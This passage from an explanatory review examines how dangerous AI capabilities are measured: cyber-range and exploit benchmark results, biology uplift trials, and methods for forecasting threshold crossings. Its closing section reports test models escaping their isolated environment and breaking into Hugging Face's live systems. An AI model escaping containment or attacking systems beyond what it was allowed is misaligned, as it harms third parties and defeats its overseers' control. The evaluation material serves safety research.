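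Astra did no better than Sol on the Evasion tasks, which test avoiding detection, and this result is at least as informative as the large gains. Since Astra scored 100% in the other two areas of the Atomic suite, the two tasks of 22 that it never solved must both be Evasion tasks. Zero Energy had no defenders watching the network, so success there depended little on evasion, the one tested skill that had not improved. A range with an active security team might have shown a much smaller difference between the models. Irregular also says that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

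OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the partial-credit test on browser flaws, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or Astra may have seen public write-ups of the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score is weak evidence of how Astra would do on new flaws.

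The same commentary gives Astra 42.4% on ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws with pass/fail scoring. A perfect score is probably impossible. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the full attack that the test requires. If the limit is 65% and noze's figure comes from the same set-up, Astra scored about two-thirds of the possible maximum.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessors

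Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many benchmarks. Epoch AI examined the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of cyber ability. Leading models had followed a roughly straight line on this index since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

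This index result is better evidence of unusual progress than any single score, because an index can draw on hard tests for strong models and easier ones for weak models. It is also partly protected against the effects of pass/fail scoring. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and a set of attacks on Ethereum financial contracts. Epoch AI scored the ranges by average steps completed and ExploitBench by the share of 16 partial goals reached. If pass/fail scoring had caused the whole jump, the jump should have largely disappeared on those two tests.

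Anthropic's comparison on Firefox, in which successful exploits rose from two to 181, supports the same conclusion. It used pass/fail scoring, but with enough attempts for the older model to score above zero. The scores could still have exaggerated the change, because an exploit can involve many steps that must all succeed. If, for illustration, each model made 300 attempts and an exploit required ten equally hard steps, reliability per step would have risen from about 61% to 95%. That is a much smaller change than the 90-fold increase in successes, but the failure rate per step would still have fallen eightfold from one model to the next.

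Ceiling effects had hidden part of the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them were nearly saturated, and the gap became visible only once newer, harder ones were available.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The most striking graph in the review shows that, at 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in public records exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and many people were suddenly searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

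Two other findings support that possibility. The start-up AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. And in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Neither finding is conclusive, because recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program, and a program with few flaws left cannot show how good the searcher is. Epoch AI concludes that the improvement in exploiting flaws was large, while the clearer gains in finding them were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

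AISI's early tests of Mythos Preview also showed an uneven gain. AISI described "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. The difference could arise because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long attack, or because the model improved at planning and recovering from mistakes, which short challenges barely test.

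### Smooth growth, faster growth or a real jump?

Steady growth at the old rate is the least plausible explanation for these results, although the scoring clearly made both cases look more abrupt than they were. If models had kept improving at their old pace, an index built from many tests should have stayed near its trend. Mythos Preview was ahead of that trend by at least three months, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, and probably by more. The calculation for Zero Energy also makes it unlikely that a modest improvement in reliability explains Astra's success.

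A sudden rise in scores is weak evidence on its own of a real jump in ability, because testers deliberately build hard tests on which current models score zero. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a similar rise from zero a year earlier. Success on easy and medium private challenges rose steadily over 18 months, while success on hard ones stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then reached about 60% by late autumn. Those figures reflect both different models and improvements in scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. They still show that a sudden rise on the hardest tests does not necessarily mean that 2026 was different in kind from earlier years.

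Faster growth fits the evidence better. Both cases involve gains on several tests with different scoring rules, and AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer. But AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from the time between the two results. Epoch AI's index does give a rate, but its review appeared in June, before OpenAI released Sol or Astra. A single model above the trend line doesn't show whether progress has sped up or there was a one-time jump. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two months after Mythos Preview, was only modestly better. That could mean that the jump was over, or that two months was too short for a larger gain.

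There may still have been a real jump in particular skills. Astra's gains were very uneven, as they would be if a model acquired separate skills at separate times. But the gains would also be uneven if the developer had trained the new model heavily on some kinds of hacking and not on others, even if the model learned gradually.

Cyber ability probably grew faster in 2026 than before, and pass/fail tests probably made that faster growth look like jumps. The evidence for faster growth is fairly strong for exploitation and long attacks, weaker for finding flaws, and absent for avoiding detection. It is still unknown whether any of these skills arrived abruptly. OpenAI had to classify its models despite this uncertainty. It placed Sol below its highest cyber threshold but could not rule out that Astra had reached it.

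### What intermediate checkpoints would add

Comparing two finished models cannot show whether the jump was real. Sol and Astra may differ in many ways, any of which could have caused the improvement. Two results also cannot show whether ability rose gradually or suddenly between them. The table illustrates this with an invented 32-step attack and five checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training. In the gradual case, the failure rate per step falls from 20% to 0.5%, by the same factor from each checkpoint to the next. In the sudden case, the entire fall happens between the third and fourth checkpoints.

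| Checkpoint | Chance of finishing, gradual case | Average steps, gradual case | Chance of finishing, sudden case | Average steps, sudden case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 2 | 7% | 11 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 3 | 35% | 20 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 4 | 66% | 26 | 85% | 29 |
| 5 | 85% | 29 | 85% | 29 |

A tester who sees only the first and last checkpoints gets identical results in both cases, even with partial credit. Testing the three checkpoints in between would easily distinguish the two cases. Checkpoints of one model also share a design and a size, so neither can explain a change between them.

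Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. AISI also tested two checkpoints, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (2026) reports that the later one finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, which had only matched GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's clear lead over GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have appeared between two versions of the same model. This suggests that the lead came from further training and makes a change in size or basic design an unlikely cause. But two checkpoints, like two releases, don't show how ability changed between them.

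A developer could afford a fuller series. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost, 12 runs of Zero Energy on each of ten checkpoints would cost about $51,000. Weaker checkpoints might cost more per run, because they would keep going until they reached the limit. A harder problem is that checkpoints from early in training can't yet follow instructions or use tools well, so developers would first have to give each one the same fine-tuning. If the ability came mostly from that fine-tuning, they would need checkpoints from that stage too.

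AISI could learn more about the gap between Sol and Astra without any new checkpoints by giving Sol a larger budget on Zero Energy and starting some of its runs deeper inside the network. If Sol finished with three times the budget, the two models would differ mainly in speed and in how much budget they need. If Sol could finish from any starting point beyond one particular step, that step would explain its score of zero.

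## What do biology tests with human participants show when success is scored yes or no?

In the cyber tests described so far, a model works alone. An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so the groups should be similar in talent and experience. A large enough gap in success is therefore probably due to the model.

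The main outcome is often scored yes or no, because someone who gets halfway through making a virus doesn't have one, and because judges can apply a clear pass mark without knowing which participants had access to the model. But a participant may work for two months and contribute only one yes or no, which is as much data as a single benchmark run.

### Nine successes among 153 people

Hong and colleagues ran their trial at the non-profit Active Site from June to August 2025. They gave 76 people the internet alone and 77 people the internet plus leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and as many attempts as they liked. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

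Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

With so few successes, the results of one or two people determine which group looks better. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The AI group would have needed 13 successes to differ significantly from the internet group, which had five. Even if the model had doubled the true completion rate, the study would probably not have detected the effect.

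The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, calculating that about 75 people per group would be enough if 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finished. At the actual completion rate, the study would have needed about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that outside forecasters were also too optimistic. The median forecast among 77 experts and experienced forecasters was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

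### How the floor hides a moderate benefit

Suppose AI help makes any participant 1.4 times as likely to succeed. On a task that 55% of people complete unaided, a group of 77 would have about 60 successes instead of 43, a difference well outside chance variation. On an outcome that 6.6% reach unaided, the same help would produce about seven successes instead of five, and chance typically moves each of those counts by two or more. This is the same floor effect that occurs in tests of models, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* accordingly calls the three-task outcome its "most demanding measure".

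The single tasks are further from the floor. The table also shows how many people reached each task's preset milestone.

| Task | Completed, internet only | Completed, with AI | Reached milestone, internet only | Reached milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 64% | 75% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |

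The AI group did better in most of these comparisons, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The closest is for completing the cell-growing task (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was significant (80% against 62%, p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. These results suggest a real benefit on the easiest of the four tasks, though the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes.

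Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks. If success on each task had been independent of the others, only about one would have. People who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others, so multiplying the separate success rates overstates how hard the whole sequence is, as it does when errors cluster in a long answer.

Partial credit also depends on where researchers set the thresholds. In the AI group, 14 people completed the virus task but only ten reached its milestone, so the milestone was evidently not a required step towards success. The milestone and the pass mark measured different quantities, and the researchers had cut the pass mark to a fifth of its original level after the trial ended. They did not yet know which samples came from which group, so they could not have deliberately favoured either one. The change still shows that a yes-or-no result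 can depend on a cut-off that reasonable people might set differently.

### Analyses chosen afterwards

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues looked for more sensitive measures. They divided four tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. They then used a second model to pool the yes-or-no results from all five tasks, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

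The figure of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are cumulative. Someone who never starts a task is behind at every later step. If AI only persuaded more people to begin, the AI group would probably lead through most of each task without any further help.

Such analyses deserve less weight because researchers who have seen the data can choose among many reasonable methods, some of which will give favourable results by luck. A useless tool judged on five independent measures has a 23% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one of them at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing their pooled model for its predictive accuracy, and the alternatives gave similar overall estimates. A modest benefit is the best guess, but the interval still includes no effect, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

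A later check of the records considerably lowered the success count for one step. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), went through the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. Judged by the pieces they used in their last attempt, 33 people had chosen correctly, and 29 of those also used a suitable method.

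Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 or 41% of 29. The first figure makes lack of bench skill look like the main obstacle. The second makes the choice of materials, where the AI models often gave wrong advice, look responsible for much of the failure. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled at the bench. Still, it suggests how a model that fixes one kind of mistake could produce an abrupt rise in a yes-or-no outcome, much as one hard step can hold up a cyber attack.

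### Anthropic's ratio of 2.53

In a 2025 trial, Anthropic tested planning rather than laboratory work. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme, so a plan could score anywhere from 0% to 100%.

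The internet group averaged 25% ± 13%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported the uplift as a ratio of 2.53. It had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk and 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that cut-off to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70.

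Every plan contained critical failures, so a yes-or-no score would have been zero in both groups and the ratio between them meaningless. Graded marks showed a large difference between the groups, which had fewer than 20 people in total. But because a plan with 63% of the marks still fails if it has one fatal error, the marks do not measure how much closer the better plans came to working.

To see how uncertain the ratio is, we can combine the relative errors of the two averages:

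relative error of ratio ≈ √((error of first average ÷ first average)² + (error of second average ÷ second average)²)

Anthropic does not say what "± 13%" means, and the meaning makes a large difference. The table shows results for three possible meanings, calculated on a logarithmic scale because it suits ratios better. The last column is based on the assumption that all values on that scale are equally likely before the data are considered.

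| Possible meaning of ± 13 points | 95% interval for the ratio | Chance that the true ratio is above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between people, nine per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% |

The interval contains the lower cut-off under every interpretation, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below it. Even under the most favourable interpretation, a trial that measured a ratio of 2.53 would need about 80 people per group to rule out 2.8 with 95% confidence. Anthropic's caution was reasonable given this uncertainty.

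Most of the error in the ratio comes from the internet group, because the same 13 points are a much larger fraction of 25 than of 63. If one of the nine people in that group had scored about 23 points lower, the group would have averaged 22.5% and the ratio would have been 2.8.

The trial could not have reached the upper cut-off, a ratio of 5. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with the model would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also listed an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible gap was 75 points.

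When the starting rate is low, a ratio can make a small gain look large. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on a study in which novices answered biology questions on a computer, objects to the study's headline figure of a 4.16-fold improvement. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so people with AI help still got most of the questions wrong. Stating both rates would have avoided the misunderstanding.

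### What a question set measures instead

The Virology Capabilities Test, the strictly scored question set mentioned at the start, covers practical problems in virology experiments. Reflection AI reports that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and it tested its own model on the rest. Each question is scored all-or-nothing, but adding up 279 results gives a much finer score than one person's success or failure.

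The question set's advantage comes partly from its number of items and partly from how easily testers can repeat it. By the formula used earlier for the smallest detectable change, one run through all 279 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between two models. The Active Site trial could reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to roughly 20%, which is a threefold increase but only slightly larger in percentage points than the difference one run of the questions can detect. Testers can run the questions ten times in an afternoon, which lowers the detectable difference to about 6 points, but nobody can repeat an eight-week trial ten times for each new model.

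Human experts average 22.1% on this test. Anthropic had set that average as its threshold, and in 2025 it declared the test saturated because even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored higher. A model that scores 40% is still far from the test's ceiling, so the test could still measure progress, but it could no longer show that a model knew less than the experts.

The Active Site trial shows a gap between knowledge and completed work. OpenAI's o3, one of the AI models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The researchers chose the models partly for their high scores on this test, yet only four of the 77 people who used them finished the core tasks.

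A trial measures the model and its user together, which can explain part of the gap. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, but beginners may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images could have helped with troubleshooting. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have closed the gap.

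Many people attribute the rest to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from experience. Jia, Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026) against relying on this barrier for security, because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The notebook evidence supports them in one respect, since bad advice was a substantial part of the problem and developers can correct it much faster than beginners can gain years of experience.

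### Late 2026

The trial's results apply to models from mid-2025, and such results become outdated quickly. METR notes that developers launched four leading models during the trial. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but better advice from the models is not yet evidence that participants would complete more of the work.

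Developers' own judgements have changed more. In 2025, Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In September 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could provide such help, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Later that month, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, whose results across its biological tests differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

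Leading models score well above the expert average on question sets, and Reflection AI reports that its Beam model is among the best on the text-only virology questions. Scores are lower on tests that resemble a working scientist's decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. They marked each of the 20 tasks against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of them (95% interval 34% to 48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33% to 49%). One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it. These tasks are harmless, so the scores are only indirect evidence about dangerous work, but they show that strong results on factual questions still overstate practical skill.

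A repeat of the Active Site trial could fail to detect further progress. After learning the first results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction that 7% of an AI-assisted group would finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the difference predicted for 2030.

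## Can a threshold crossing be foreseen from earlier models?

A model that fails every run of a test may still be close to passing it, and researchers have tried several ways to detect this. They train weak models further on the task, estimate how often a model produces a rare output, or measure how much help it needs from an expert. Others combine many pass/fail results into one gradual scale and follow the trend. These methods have had some success at predicting a short way ahead, but none has reliably predicted when a model would gain a hazardous ability.

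### Training weaker models on the task

Fine-tuning a model on solved examples can bring out an ability that the model is otherwise too weak to show. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this effect to forecast when stronger models would show the ability without fine-tuning:

1. They took copies of a small model, saved during its training, that scored close to chance when given only a few solved examples in the prompt.
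2. They fine-tuned the copies on different amounts of data from the task.
3. For each amount, they found the training loss at which the fine-tuned copies began to improve. With more data, weaker copies improved too.
4. They extended this pattern back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

The calculation uses two formulas, fitted together:

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

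Here E is the loss at which improvement begins, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants. Du and colleagues could locate this loss only after a model had passed it, but Snell and colleagues try to find it beforehand.

The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a freely available model family. They used only 3-billion-parameter copies of the model to forecast the turning point for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the best of the small copies to see how early a forecast could succeed.

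| Test | Training computation at the turning point, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

These are best cases, because they count the earliest success even if a later forecast failed, as one did on GSM8K. The distances are also short. The largest GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation to train as the next largest, so a developer could go in one step from a model too far below the turning point for the method to work to a model past it.

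An error of 0.1 in the loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They forecast that scores would start to rise once the loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (90% interval roughly 250 to 500 billion). Checking this forecast would require training a larger LLaMA 2. If a fall of 0.15 takes a model 4.6 times as large, an error of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a factor of three in size.

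The method predicts when scores will start to rise, not when they will reach a particular threshold. Applying it to a hazardous task would probably take hundreds of worked examples, and training on them would make the model more dangerous. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills, as it does on a cyber range.

### Rare outputs at large numbers of attempts

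A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate what the larger number will produce. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model gives a harmful output, either by calculating the probability of a particular text or by sampling many answers. They then convert each probability to a score:

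score = −ln(−ln p)

In theory, the score of the worst prompt rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The researchers fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Extending the line then gives about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

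Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, though, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, measured on a logarithmic scale. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

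The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. All the prompts came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when one fails.

The bigger limitation is that the forecast applies to more use of the same model, not to its successor. A developer could measure the worst prompts for several successive models and look for a trend, but Jones and colleagues did not test this. The sample-until-success method described earlier extrapolates between models, but its forecasts covered only a small increase in model size.

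### Counting an expert's help

If a model gets stuck on a task, an expert can nudge it along, and the amount of help needed might show how far the model is from succeeding alone. Phuong and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2024, which Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain and test. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, and the testers rank them by the probability that the model gives them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. If that is number i on the list:

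help = log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

estimated chance of succeeding alone = product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all steps

If the expert chooses the model's third suggestion, this counts as 3.6 bits of help, but choosing the first still counts as one bit, although the model may have needed no help. If the expert accepts the first suggestion at each of five steps, the model's estimated chance of success is 3%, even if it would always have succeeded alone.

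Højmark and colleagues compared such estimates with real success rates on a set of harmless multi-step tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. The estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the true rates. The number of bits might still fall steadily as models improve, which would make it a useful warning sign, but checking this requires results from more than one generation of models.

Phuong and colleagues also used milestones. Testers start the model at each milestone in turn, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole task. For the task where two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that this method gave an upper limit below one in 2,700 for completing the whole task. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have ruled out only rates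 above about 9%. The milestone limit is much lower because it multiplies four uncertain rates, and it holds only if the model has to pass every milestone.

Højmark and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were accurate for nearly all ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the true success rate lay outside the 97.5% interval on seven of the ten, because agents had found other ways to reach the answer. For a hazardous task, this error is dangerous because it makes a model look further from success than it is.

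### How time horizons work

A time horizon summarises a model's results on many tasks by the length of task it can complete, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Testers time experts on each task, have the model attempt the same tasks, and score each run pass or fail. They then fit an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

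success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. In METR's data it was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. With that value, two models would have these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Model with a 1-hour horizon | Model with a 2-hour horizon |
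|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 64% |
| 5 hours | 20% | 31% |
| 25 hours | 6% | 10% |

Each run is still all-or-nothing, but a suite with tasks of many lengths will usually contain some that a given model passes about half the time. The horizon can therefore rise gradually while the hardest tasks remain unsolved, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

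A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, though the model may finish them in minutes. The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. If horizons double every seven months, models would reach a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length about 16 months before they reach 80%.

### What one curve can hide

The fit assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steadily improving model would pass through the flat region quickly, so its time horizon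 would appear to jump.

The curve can also hide a real jump on one kind of task. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks spread evenly over ten doublings of human time, and ten of them require a skill that the model lacks. The model solves half of the other 90. The next model learns the missing skill and solves half of those ten as well, but is otherwise no better. The total rises from 45 to 50, and the horizon grows by a little more than half a doubling. If the horizon normally doubles every five months, this would look like about three months of ordinary progress, even if the new skill were what mattered most to an attacker.

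Real models do vary this much between tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though they did better overall. METR's original paper found that models performed much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. But forecasting when models will reach a particular horizon requires the level as well as the trend. With a doubling time of five months, a factor of 2.3 moves the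 date by six months.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

A token limit also affects the result, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a human would take on the task. A fixed limit therefore stops runs on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the best models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger limit, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on the limit testers set.

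### How well the trends predicted the next models

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from late 2024. The next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Starting from there, the horizon would reach eight hours in 39 months on the November trend and in 23 months on the February trend. About eight months after that release, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded on every run of all six tasks in the suite that AISI expected to take an expert more than eight hours.

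Before those two models, the trend had looked stable. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. This check measures how much the estimate depends on each past model, but it cannot establish whether the next model will follow the trend. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. AISI was later surprised by results on Zero Energy, which makes an isolated break seem less likely, though that range is not part of the time-horizon suite.

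*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar miss on METR's software tasks. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. But the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is close to the previous record, so the suite could not show clearly how far off the forecast was.

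In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also extended capability trends to assess the risks from the next six months of development, "absent a trend break". This is a sensible way to bound the risk from ordinary progress, but it leaves out sudden jumps, which have to be judged separately.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

The newest models are also close to the ceiling of AISI's cyber tests. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of those six. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

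If a model passes all six of the longest tasks, the data cannot show where its success rate would start to fall, so its horizon might be 15 hours or 100. Passing all six also does not prove an 80% horizon of eight hours, because the model's true success rate on similar tasks could be as low as 61%, by the Wilson interval used earlier. The task lengths are uncertain too, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks, relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and has only a few timings for the six longest.

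Once a model scores close to 100% on a test, forecasters can no longer use that test to track progress, just when they most need to. Even if the next model is twice as good, it will also score close to 100%, and progress will seem to stop. If testers then add harder tasks, the newer model may seem to leap ahead, although it was already better before they added them.

METR had the same difficulty with software and AI research. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

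Longer tasks make it possible to test more capable models, but they make the time scale less reliable because testers usually have to estimate how long a human would take instead of measuring it. Open-ended tasks are a different problem because no program can check the answers. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models were still improving exponentially on some of the work that a program can check, so a single time horizon for both kinds of task would be misleading.

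### Did earlier tests imply the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, a review for Epoch AI, Barry (2026) concludes that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack.

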